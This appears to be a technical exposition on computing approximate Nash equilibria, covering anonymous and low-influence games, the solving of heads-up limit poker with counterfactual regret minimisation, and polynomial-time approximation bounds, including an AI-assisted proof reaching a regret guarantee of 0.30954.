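Balancing is much easier if everyone cares about the same group, as in the bridge game. In an anonymous game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who those others are. Players may still have different preferences. With 1,000 players and two actions, such a game has two million payoffs to list, compared with about 10³⁰⁴ for a general game. Even a search that takes polynomial time in the size of the general list would take far too long to be practical.

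Daskalakis and Papadimitriou study the two-action case in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007). Rounding changes an action's expected payoff by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the head count. They prove that we can always round to multiples of 1/k so that this distance is at most a constant times 1/√k, whatever the number of players.

Rounding each probability to the nearest multiple doesn't achieve this. Suppose each of 1,000 players chooses the second action with probability 0.001, and k = 100. Nearest rounding turns every probability into 0, so nobody ever chooses the second action, whereas before rounding at least one player did about 63% of the time. The distance is therefore about 0.63, and a finer grid doesn't help until its steps are about as small as the probabilities.

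Daskalakis and Papadimitriou therefore sort the probabilities into the intervals between neighbouring grid points, round some in each interval up and the rest down, and carry any remainder into the next interval. In the example, 100 players get probability 0.01 and the other 900 get 0, so the expected count is still 1. When many players each have a small probability, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on its mean. Here the distribution of the other players' count changes by at most 0.02, and the rounded profile is a well-supported 0.04-equilibrium. The one-player-at-a-time argument would show only that each payoff changes by at most about 1.8.

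For probabilities nearer 1/2, the rounding has to preserve the variance of the count as well as the mean. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou therefore drop the carrying between intervals and accept a slightly larger error in the mean.

To find an equilibrium, the algorithm treats each of the k + 1 grid strategies as a separate action and tries possible counts of how many players use each. The counts determine all the payoffs, so the algorithm can list the grid strategies that would satisfy each player. A network-flow calculation then checks whether the players can be assigned to strategies on their lists in those numbers. The running time is n^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial for a fixed ε but quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 players and k = 100, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible sets of counts.

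Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, showed that the search can skip most of these profiles. For any k, there is an approximate equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/k that takes one of two forms. Either at most k³ players randomise, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/k², or all the players who randomise use the same probability, a multiple of 1/(kn).

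The second form works because a head count with many contributors is approximately normal, and identical players can reproduce its mean and variance. Suppose 500 players choose the second action with probability 0.5 and 500 with probability 0.3. The count has a mean of 400 and a variance of 230. If 941 players instead use probability 0.425 and the other 59 never choose the second action, the mean and variance are almost the same. The grid for the shared probability gets finer as n grows, but the algorithm has only one such probability to find.

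Matching more moments than the mean and variance brings the distributions even closer. *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* (2011) proves that if all probabilities are at most 1/2 and the first r moments of two counts agree, the distance between their distributions falls exponentially in r.

With more than two actions, the number of players choosing one action no longer determines the numbers choosing the others. In their 2008 paper, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou still bound the rounding error independently of n, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. Halving the bound requires a grid more than 32 times as fine, and they describe the resulting algorithm as impractical.

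### When each player has little influence

The bridge game is sensitive to rounding because one extra driver can cause a jam. Suppose instead that congestion builds up gradually, so that driving pays 1 minus the share of the other commuters who drive, while the train pays 0.6. In equilibrium, each commuter drives with probability 0.4. If we round every probability to 1/3, driving pays 0.667 and each commuter's regret is about 0.044, compared with 0.33 when the bridge could jam.

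Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, measure this sensitivity by the most that one player's change of action can alter another player's payoff. Call this influence λ. It is about 0.001 in the congestion game and 1 in the bridge game. When we replace one opponent's strategy, we move probability between actions whose effects differ by at most λ, so each step of the rounding argument costs only λ times as much. Goldberg, Marmolejo-Cossío and Wu (2016), in *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games*, prove a similar bound on the change in payoffs. The bound on regret becomes

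λ(n − 1)m/(2k).

If λ is 1/n, this is below m/(2k) for any number of players. With 1,000 players and two actions each, k = 10 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1, whereas the general bound required k = 9,990.

The congestion game doesn't need randomisation, because it has an exact equilibrium with k = 1. If exactly 400 people drive, each driver earns slightly more than 0.6 and would earn only 0.6 on the train. A train passenger who switched to driving would earn slightly less than 0.6.

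Azrieli and Shmaya prove that every game with small enough influence has an approximate equilibrium of this kind. They draw a single action from each player's equilibrium strategy. The surprises in the opponents' actions mostly cancel, so with positive probability every action earns nearly its expected payoff for every player. The resulting slack is

ε = λ√(8n ln(2mn)).

For 1,000 players with two actions each and λ = 1/1,000, the original formula gives ε = 0.26, and using McDiarmid's inequality reduces this to 0.13. For 10,000 players and λ = 1/10,000, the original formula gives about 0.09.

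For a fixed number of actions, λ therefore has to fall somewhat faster than 1/√n for ε to approach zero. This condition is nearly the best possible. Azrieli and Shmaya divide the players into two equal groups. Each player chooses heads or tails and uses that choice in a game of matching pennies against every member of the other group. Influence is of order 1/√n in this game, but the roles of who wants to match whom can be assigned so that, without randomisation, some player always loses many more games than they win and has a substantial regret.

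This limit does not apply to anonymous games. Azrieli and Shmaya prove that every anonymous game has an ε-equilibrium without randomisation, with ε = 2mλ, for any number of players. With 1,000 players, two actions each and λ = 0.001, ε is 0.004.

A game can also be modified so that each player has little influence. *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (Babichenko, 2013) does this by replacing each player with k copies. Each copy chooses one action and plays against the average behaviour of the other players' copies. One copy changes that average by only 1/k, so its influence is at most 1/k. If three of a player's ten copies choose an action, the original player uses it with probability 0.3. An approximate equilibrium in which no copy randomises therefore gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game in which every probability is a multiple of 1/k. This argument needs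 k proportional to n(log n + log m), or to d(log n + log m) in a network game, so the later sampling theorem improves on it.

Finding these equilibria may still be hard. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) shows that the search is PPAD-complete for compactly described games in which each player has little influence on the others' payoffs. If the game is also anonymous, a network-flow algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

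## Computer poker: measuring epsilon in a very large game

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports an approximate equilibrium of the whole game and a measurement of its error. The measurement relies on the game being zero-sum.

### Exploitability

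Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff, so that the column player gets −u(x, y). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a value v. The row player has a strategy that earns at least v against any opponent, and the column player has one that never concedes more than v on average. The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its worst-case result falls short of this guarantee:

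- e₁(x) = v − min_y u(x, y),
- e₂(y) = max_x u(x, y) − v.

Regret depends on both players' strategies, whereas exploitability depends on only one strategy and takes every possible opponent into account. When we add the two exploitabilities, v cancels and leaves max_x u(x, y) − min_y u(x, y), which is also the sum of the two regrets at (x, y), as in the zero-sum rounding example.

The individual figures can still differ. Suppose these are the row player's payoffs:

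| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −0.1 | −0.2 |

When the players choose Bottom and Left, each could gain 0.1 by switching, so this is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. But the value of the game is 0 and Bottom can lose 0.2, so Bottom's exploitability is 0.2, while Left's is 0. In general, an ε-Nash equilibrium limits each player's exploitability to 2ε. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) states the limit as ε for each player, which is correct only for the average of the two players' exploitabilities.

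Poker researchers usually report that average. Players alternate as dealer, and the game's value over two hands with the seats swapped is zero, so researchers can compute the average without knowing v.

### Why the players' errors add

Many algorithms find an equilibrium by having two programs play each other repeatedly and adjust their strategies. Suppose they play T rounds. A player's average regret is now the extra payoff per round that the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. (It can be negative, unlike regret at a fixed profile.)

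Let w be the row player's average payoff, and x̄ and ȳ the players' average strategies. Since expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a fixed strategy x would have earned u(x, ȳ) per round. The average regrets are therefore

- max_x u(x, ȳ) − w for the row player,
- w − min_y u(x̄, y) for the column player.

If neither exceeds ε, adding them gives

max_x u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε.

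The left side is the sum of the two regrets at the profile (x̄, ȳ). Neither regret can be negative, so each is at most 2ε and the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The errors add exactly, so average regrets of 0.01 and 0.03 produce average strategies whose regrets sum to 0.04.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

To use this result in poker, a program needs to keep its regret low without listing all its strategies. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues did this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) by keeping a separate regret for each action at each decision point. A decision point, or information set, contains all the situations that look the same to the player, who sees the betting and some of the cards but not the opponent's hand.

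The method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), starts by choosing every action with equal probability. In each iteration, it calculates how much more each action at a decision point would have earned than the current strategy. It multiplies this difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that point if the player tried to get there, then adds the result to the action's running total. The next strategy plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. If three actions have totals of 6, 2 and −3, their probabilities become 75%, 25% and 0%. At the end, the program averages its strategies, giving more weight at each decision point to the strategies that were more likely to reach it.

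A player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's decision points. If there are D of them with at most m actions each, and the payoffs span a range of U, then

average regret ≤ U · D · √m / √T.

Reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations, and keeping it the same with twice as many decision points takes four times as many. The bound is very pessimistic in practice. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion iterations on a simplified game with 57 million decision points, for which the bound on regret is more than a thousand times the payoff range. The strategy they found could lose only 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand within that game. For poker, they proved a tighter bound that does not grow with the number of card groups, and in their tests the iterations needed grew in proportion to the number of decision points rather than its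 square.

### Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues announced their solution of the full limit game in January 2015 and called the program Cepheus. They treated hands that differ only by an exchange of suits as the same, which left 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points. They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative totals to zero after each iteration. An action whose total falls to −3 can then be played again as soon as it proves useful, rather than only after its later gains exceed 3.

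The regrets and strategy would have filled 262 terabytes, so the researchers rounded the numbers to integers and compressed them to less than 11 terabytes. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines and completed 1,579 iterations. The researchers kept the last strategies because the averages turned out to be more exploitable. The proof above doesn't cover the rounding or this choice, but a direct measurement of the final strategies includes the effects of both.

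Measuring exploitability means finding the opponent who wins the most against the poker program. Visiting every state of the game would take ten years at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presents an algorithm that avoids most of this work by following only the public events, which are the bets and the shared cards. At each step, the algorithm handles all of a player's possible hands together. At the end, it sorts the hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair. It also combines equivalent suits and splits the game into independent parts. The calculation takes 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

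Poker results are usually measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb, and professionals aim to win at least 50 from a weaker opponent. Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. Against any opponent, its strategy earns at least 87.7 mbb on average as dealer and loses at most 89.7 in the other seat, so the value of the game to the dealer is between these figures. The gap of about 2 mbb is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, which is also the sum of their regrets, so the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of about 2 mbb. Since a player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, this is about 0.00004 on the unit scale.

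Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal the remaining error. They imagine an opponent who knows the best counter-strategy and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. If the standard deviation is 5 big blinds per hand, the average result over that many hands has a standard deviation of 0.64 mbb. At an exploitability of 1.64 times this, or 1.05 mbb, the opponent would still have a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. They therefore set the threshold at 1 mbb.

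The error can still be detected. At 0.986 mbb, the opponent has about a 6% chance of finishing behind. A standard test that wrongly rejects an exact solution 5% of the time would detect the error in about 46% of such lifetimes. A computer could also play far more hands, but it doesn't need to when it can calculate the exploitability directly.

Results against actual opponents are a poor substitute for that calculation, as earlier programs from the same research group show:

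| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its 2007 predecessor did, but was far more exploitable. Cepheus plays safely and does not adjust to a particular opponent's weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) instead trains a program on small poker games to depart from equilibrium when an opponent makes mistakes.

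### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game much larger. *SpinGPT* (2025) recounts that two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, beat professionals at the two-player version in 2017, but those victories do not give a value of ε.

Researchers often test recent programs with local best response, which looks for a good counter-strategy but may miss the best one. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, so a large loss proves that a strategy is weak, but a strategy with a small loss may still be highly exploitable. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) evaluates a no-limit strategy with this test and with matches against Slumbot, an established program. The strategy was trained for four days without merging hands or restricting bets to a fixed list.

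Faster implementations are also extending what CFR can handle. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling a game into a fixed sequence of operations for a graphics processor.

### Why a finer simplification can do worse

Most poker programs before Cepheus solved a smaller game and used the resulting strategy in the real one. Zinkevich and colleagues divided the hands in each betting round into ten groups by their chances of winning, and their program treated all hands in a group alike. In no-limit poker, programs also restrict bets to a few sizes and interpret any other bet as one of these.

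An equilibrium of a simplified game protects a player only against opponents with the same restrictions, so it can be far from an equilibrium of the full game. Zinkevich and colleagues' strategy was exploitable for only 2.2 mbb within the simplified game, but Hyperborean 2007, which came from the same group and used a variant of CFR, was exploitable for 298.1 mbb in the full game.

Adding detail does not always help. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, illustrate this with a zero-sum game in which the row player receives:

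| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. If we leave out columns c and d, any probability of B from 5/8 to 1 is an equilibrium strategy. These strategies, which include the correct one, guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33 in the full game. If we restore c but not d, the only equilibrium strategy chooses B with probability 6/11. This guarantees just 3.27 in the full game, because the opponent can respond with d. The more detailed game therefore produces a worse strategy than any equilibrium of the less detailed one. Restoring c moves the row player towards A, but the game still lacks d, which the opponent would use to exploit that move.

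Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em. Here is the exploitability of the first player's strategy, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, when the simplified game allows different bet sizes:

| Bets the player may use | Opponent has the same bets | Opponent has all bets |
|---|---|---|
| All-in only | 238.0 | 5.7 |
| Pot or all-in | 373.3 | 2.8 |
| Half pot, pot, twice pot or all-in | 94.0 | 0.4 |

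In the middle column, adding a pot-sized bet raises exploitability by more than half. In the last column, extra bets never raise it, and Waugh and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When the opponent is unrestricted, solving the game maximises the player's true worst-case payoff, and a larger choice of strategies cannot lower that maximum. But representing an unrestricted opponent is usually about as hard as solving the full game. CFR-BR, which does use an unrestricted opponent, searched the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011 for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game, and reduced exploitability from 106.0 to 37.1 mbb.

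Such reversals may be uncommon in larger games. When Johanson and colleagues made card groups finer in limit hold'em, exploitability fell consistently with each of four grouping methods. But running CFR for longer on the same simplified game eventually made the resulting strategy more exploitable in the full game, even as its error in the simplified game kept falling. They compare this to overfitting, in which a program adapts too closely to its training data. So a smaller ε in the simplified game is not always worth the extra computation.

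### Error bounds for simplified games

A guarantee for the full game requires a bound on how much the simplification changes payoffs and probabilities. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, give such a guarantee for games where players choose from a continuous range of values, such as prices, and the simplification keeps only some of them. If replacing each choice with the nearest remaining value changes no payoff by more than δ and leaves all chance probabilities the same, then every exact equilibrium of the simplified game is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the original.

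If a single choice ranges from 0 to 1 and payoffs change at most as fast as the choice does, rounding to the nearest of k evenly spaced values moves the choice by at most 1/(2k). The guarantee is then ε = 1/k, or 0.1 with ten values. When several choices affect an outcome, δ must cover their combined effect. Errors in the chance probabilities add a term for each level of the game tree, multiplied by the highest payoff.

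Under these conditions, spacing the choices evenly minimises the bound, yet strong poker programs space their bets unevenly. One program used bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, plus all-in. Kroer and Sandholm's theorem requires every choice in the range to lead to a continuation of the same shape, and they suggest that poker falls outside it because different bets lead to different possibilities later. For example, a player with 2.5 chips who bets 1 can still call a raise of 1, but a player who bets 2 cannot.

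Merging hands causes a different problem. In a zero-sum example from Kroer and Sandholm's *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018), the simplification merges two of a player's decision points. The opponent's strategy makes one action correct at the first point and the other correct at the second. After the merge, the player can't tell the points apart, so instead of always choosing correctly they have to guess, which loses an average of 1/2 on payoffs that run from −1 to 1. The simplification changes no payoffs, so no bound based on payoff differences alone could account for this loss.

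Earlier bounds excluded such cases by requiring merged situations to have matching histories of decisions. In one of them, the error grows with the number of decision points. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) replaces that number with the height of the game tree, which is far smaller. For simplifications in which players never forget what they knew, an earlier bound by Kroer and Sandholm depends on the payoff error without multiplying it by either quantity.

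Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 framework drops the requirement of matching histories and accounts for the error exactly. It is also the first to cover approximate solutions. If the simplified game is solved to within ε′, the error in the full game is at most ε′ plus terms for the differences between the games. But those terms depend on the strategies found, so they cannot give a useful guarantee in advance. To get one, Kroer and Sandholm have to restore a weaker form of the requirement, and the best practical methods for grouping poker hands do not meet even this weaker form.

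### Three or more players

With more than two players, low average regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium. In the game of the old and new standards, suppose both players choose the old standard in odd rounds and the new one in even rounds. They average 0.55 each, more than any fixed choice would have earned, so neither has positive average regret. But their average strategies are the independent half-and-half mixtures from before, at which each player has a regret of 0.225. Adding a third player who makes no decisions and pays the other two their winnings turns this into a three-player zero-sum game. The two-player proof fails here because canceling the players' average payoffs no longer leaves only their regrets at the average strategies.

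Even an exact equilibrium strategy offers less protection in a three-player game than in a two-player zero-sum game, where no opponent can push its expected payoff below the value of the game. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, everyone expects to break even and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still tossing a coin, differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

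Kroer and Sandholm's 2018 bounds hold for any number of players, but an ε-Nash guarantee does not rule out such losses. Programs can still play well without a stronger guarantee. According to *SpinGPT*, Pluribus defeated professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, although one of the best professionals roughly broke even.

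## Fast algorithms: how small a slack can be reached as players are added

In a two-player zero-sum game like heads-up poker, a program can bring ε as close to zero as we like by running longer. In other two-player games, the sampling search is too slow, and if PPAD-ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium in every game once ε is small enough. Researchers have looked for the smallest ε that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee in every game. The best guarantee for two players is now about 0.31, and the guaranteed ε gets larger with each added player.

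### Three steps to a regret of one half

In 2006, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found an algorithm simple enough to run by hand. In the ticket game it works like this:

1. The passenger starts with any action, say buying.
2. The inspector chooses a best response. Skipping pays 1 and checking pays 0.8, so the inspector skips.
3. The passenger chooses a best response to skipping, which is dodging, and then plays the first action and this one with probability 1/2 each.

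Against an inspector who always skips, the passenger earns 0.6 by buying, 1 by dodging and 0.8 with the mixture, so the passenger's regret is 0.2. Against this mixture, the inspector earns 0.5 by skipping and 0.8 by checking, so the inspector's regret is 0.3. These strategies therefore form a 0.3-Nash equilibrium.

In any game, the first player uses a best response half the time. The starting action, used the other half, falls short of it by at most 1, so the first player's regret is at most 1/2. The second player's action is a best response to the starting action, so switching gains nothing when the first player uses the starting action and at most 1 otherwise. The second player's regret is therefore also at most 1/2.

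The algorithm can do this badly even in matching pennies, where a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. If the player who wants to match starts with heads, the opponent shows tails. The first player then mixes heads and tails equally while the opponent always shows tails, and could raise their expected payoff from 1/2 to 1 by always showing tails too.

The algorithm uses at most two actions per player. The random games that rule out small supports also show that no algorithm with this limit can guarantee a slack below 1/2. Later algorithms therefore use linear programs to spread probability over more actions.

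### From 1/2 to 1/3

In 2006, Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis guaranteed a slack of 0.75. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reached 1/2 later that year and (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, in 2007. By the end of 2007, Bosse, Byrka and Markakis had reached 1/2 − 1/(3√6), about 0.364, and Tsaknakis and Spirakis had reached 0.3393. No one improved on 0.3393 for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li lowered the guarantee to 0.30954. From 0.3393 onwards, each guarantee is the stated constant plus an amount we can make as small as we like by running the algorithm longer.

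Tsaknakis and Spirakis minimise the larger of the two players' regrets directly. Their algorithm first adjusts the strategies until both regrets are equal, then uses a linear program to find the direction in which a small change of strategies reduces the larger regret fastest. It takes a step in that direction and repeats the process until no small step reduces the larger regret. It can stop at a profile with substantial regret, because the larger regret is not a convex function of the two strategies together.

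Let (x, y) be a stuck profile, and let g be its regret, which is the same for both players. The final linear program gives a best response x* to y, a best response y* to x, and weights ρ and 1 − ρ for the row and column players' regrets. If we measure the regrets by the gains from switching to x* and y*, no small step lowers their weighted average.

Suppose the column player moves a small probability θ from y to y*. The column player's regret falls from g to (1 − θ)g. The row player's gain from switching to x* becomes

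(1 − θ)g + θ[u₁(x*, y*) − u₁(x, y*)].

The weighted average must not fall below g, so ρ[u₁(x*, y*) − u₁(x, y*)] is at least g. Payoffs are never negative, so u₁(x*, y*) is at least g/ρ. By the same argument, u₂(x*, y*) is at least g/(1 − ρ). No payoff exceeds 1, so if the players use x* and y*, their regrets are at most

- 1 − g/ρ for the row player,
- 1 − g/(1 − ρ) for the column player.

The bound on regret at this second profile gets smaller as the regret at the stuck profile grows. If ρ is 1/2, the regret is at most g at the stuck profile and at most 1 − 2g at the second, so at least one of the two profiles has regret at most 1/3.

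Unequal weights are less favourable. With ρ = 0.618 and g = 0.382, the row player's regret at (x*, y*) can also be 0.382. The column player's regret there is zero, so we can reduce the larger regret by moving probability q of the column player's strategy from y* back to y. The row player's regret shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, because x* is an exact best response to y, and the column player's regret rises by at most q. With q = 0.276, neither regret exceeds 0.276. If we choose the best q for each g and ρ, the worst case is at ρ ≈ 0.58, where the guarantee is 0.3393.

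Li and Li cite earlier work showing that this guarantee is tight, meaning that the algorithm's regret reaches it in some games. A better proof therefore could not lower it. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis changed the step after the descent by adding a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's two strategies, such as y and y*, and combining it with the other strategies. This lowered the guarantee to 1/3, which is also tight for their algorithm. Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that further progress might need a radically different approach, possibly a randomised one.

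### How Li and Li got below 1/3

Li and Li's algorithm is deterministic and still uses the descent. Li and Li began work after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint reporting a guarantee of 1/3 − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and they looked for a construction that would improve on 1/3 by more than that.

They add two operations. The first, SimpleMixing, fixes one player's strategy and uses a linear program to choose the other's, minimizing the larger of the two players' regrets. In the ticket game, if the passenger keeps the half-and-half mixture from the three-step algorithm and the inspector checks with probability 0.625 instead of always skipping, both regrets become 0.1125. The larger regret was previously 0.3. The second operation, OptimalMixing, lets the row player mix x with x* and the column player mix y with y*, and searches for the pair of proportions that minimizes the larger regret.

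The full algorithm runs the descent once and then applies SimpleMixing four times. The first two calls fix x* and y*. Each of these calls also returns an extra strategy from the dual of its linear program, and the last two calls fix those strategies. OptimalMixing supplies a fifth candidate, and the algorithm keeps the best of the five.

A best response gives a comparison of only one player's payoffs, while the linear program in SimpleMixing gives an inequality that involves both players' regrets and holds for every strategy the free player can choose, including those from the other calls. To prove the guarantee, Li and Li suppose that all five candidates have regret above some r and substitute the strategies into each other's inequalities. Eliminating the payoffs leaves only five unknowns, all weights from the linear programs. Exact computer calculations show that no values of these unknowns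 satisfy the inequalities if r is above 0.30954.

The inequalities can hold at 0.30954, but there may be no game that produces the numbers satisfying them, so the algorithm may be better than its guarantee.

### Searching for algorithms with AI

Li and Li built on LegoNE, a framework in which an algorithm is a short program made from standard steps, such as "find a best response" or "mix these two strategies equally". Each step comes with the inequalities it guarantees. Many of these hold for every strategy, but LegoNE applies them only to the strategies that appear in the program. It then treats each payoff and regret as an unknown and solves for the largest final regret that the inequalities allow. The size of this optimisation problem does not depend on how many actions the game has.

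For the three-step algorithm, the problem reduces to maximizing the larger of a/2 and b/2, where a and b are regrets between 0 and 1, so the maximum is 1/2. LegoNE's bound is always valid, but it may be higher than the algorithm's true worst case because the unknown numbers need not come from a real game.

In the first LegoNE searches, a language model combined steps from a fixed list and produced a three-player algorithm with a guarantee of 1/2, compared with 0.6 before. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a larger role in the two-player result. It proposed and refined the algorithms, formulated the properties of their steps, developed the proof and wrote the programs that check it. Li and Li consider the proof already too complex for people to handle reliably without such help. They spent a long time with Codex trying to get below 0.3, but the proofs became too complicated to complete.

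For symmetric games, a guarantee below 0.3 is already available. In a symmetric game, the players have the same actions, and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs. Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, look for a single strategy that both players can use. Write A_ij for the payoff of action i against action j. They set up an auxiliary zero-sum game in which one side picks two actions, i and j, the other picks k, and the first side receives

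A_ik − A_kj.

Let v be the value of this game. If both original players use the second side's optimal strategy, each has regret at most v. The first side's strategy for picking i earns at least v against every action and at least 2v against itself, so if both players use it, each has regret at most 1 − 2v. At least one of these two bounds is at most 1/3.

To do better, Jaillet and Farina repeatedly repair the strategy that earns 2v against itself. Each time, they take the actions that are nearly best against it and solve a zero-sum game restricted to those actions. If some mixture of them earns at least 1 − ε against each of them, both players can use that mixture with a regret of at most ε. Otherwise, there is a mixture against which none of these actions earns more than 1 − ε, and blending a little of it into the strategy makes deviating to them less profitable. One repair gives a guarantee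 of about 0.323, and thirteen give 0.3. With more repairs, the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

### Adding one player at a time

These methods rely on linear programs, so they do not carry over directly to three or more players. Briest, Goldberg and Röglin (*Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players*, 2008) and Hémon and colleagues independently found a way to reuse an algorithm designed for fewer players.

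Suppose an algorithm guarantees a regret of α with n players, and we add one more:

1. The new player fixes any action s. The others now face an n-player game, and the algorithm finds them an α-Nash equilibrium.
2. The new player finds a best response t to their strategies.
3. The new player uses s with probability 1/(2 − α) and t with probability (1 − α)/(2 − α).

Each of the original players could gain at most α when the new player uses s, and at most 1 when the new player uses t. Their regret is therefore at most

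α/(2 − α) + (1 − α)/(2 − α) = 1/(2 − α).

The new player has no regret when using t and at most 1 when using s, which also gives a bound of 1/(2 − α). The three-step algorithm is the case n = 1. A single player can choose the best action, so α is 0 and the guarantee for two players is 1/2.

These are the guarantees from three different starting points, leaving out the arbitrarily small additions:

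| Players | From one player, α = 0 | From two players, α = 0.30954 | From three players, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.310 | |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.592 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0.710 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.775 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 0.816 | 4/5 |

The three-player algorithm from LegoNE gives the best guarantees for three or more players. It did not come from this extension, which gives only 0.592 for three players even with Li and Li's two-player algorithm. But its guarantee for n players is 1 − 1/(n − 1), which still approaches the uninformative value of 1 as n grows.

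The slack in the first column, 1 − 1/n, is the smallest that methods using a fixed number of actions per player can guarantee. Briest and colleagues prove this by extending the random win-or-lose game to n players, with one winner per outcome. Some player then wins at most 1/n of the time and can gain at least 1 − 1/n by switching to an action that always wins.

### No fixed slack for every number of players

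Deng and colleagues prove that if PPAD-ETH holds, then for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players C for which no polynomial-time algorithm always finds an ε-Nash equilibrium. So no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed slack below 1, such as 0.9, for every number of players, even if the polynomial may differ for each number. The result also covers weak approximate equilibria, in which a fixed fraction of the players may be dissatisfied, for any fraction below 1.

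They start from a two-player game in which even a δ-Nash equilibrium is hard to find, for some small fixed δ. From it they build a C-player game in which a much larger slack ε is just as hard to achieve. An action in the new game is a list of t entries, and each entry names one action for each of the two original players. Once everyone has chosen a list, t rounds of filtering decide the payoffs:

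1. Every list starts with the same weight. In each round, we look at the corresponding entry of every list. Weighted by the lists' current weights, these entries give a mixed strategy for each original player.
2. An entry's score is the average of what its two actions would earn against these mixed strategies.
3. The filter lowers the weights of low-scoring lists until the total weight is a fixed fraction q of what it was before the round. Lists with high enough scores lose nothing.

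A player receives 1 if their list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise. After t rounds, the total weight is q^t times the original, so the players' average payoff is at most q^t, which is close to zero when t is large enough.

Suppose we have an ε-Nash equilibrium of the new game. We run the same filter on the average of the players' mixed strategies. If almost all the weight in some round lies on entries with nearly the highest score, the two original players are nearly always using actions that are close to best responses, so that round's mixed strategies are a δ-Nash equilibrium of the original game.

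If this does not happen in any round, we can combine the highest-scoring entry from each round into one list. This list never loses weight, because every round has enough weight on much lower scores for the filter to remove. When C is large, the lists the players draw resemble the average, so any player who switched to this list would receive 1 almost every time. The average regret would then be close to 1, so the profile could not have been an ε-Nash equilibrium.

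Because t and C depend on δ and ε but not on the original game's number of actions, the new payoff table is only polynomially larger than the old one, although the polynomial is enormous. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.9, the construction needs at least 59 rounds, and the C required by the proof has hundreds of digits. The algorithms in the table above reach 0.9 for up to ten players, and the theorem does not settle whether 0.9 is achievable for, say, twenty.

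### Exact thresholds in graphical games

For graphical games with two actions per player, the limit is known exactly. If every player tosses a fair coin, each plays the worse action with probability 1/2, and its payoff is at most 1 below that of the better action. Every player's regret is therefore at most 1/2 on any network. This matches the hardness result for slacks below 1/2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller slack unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

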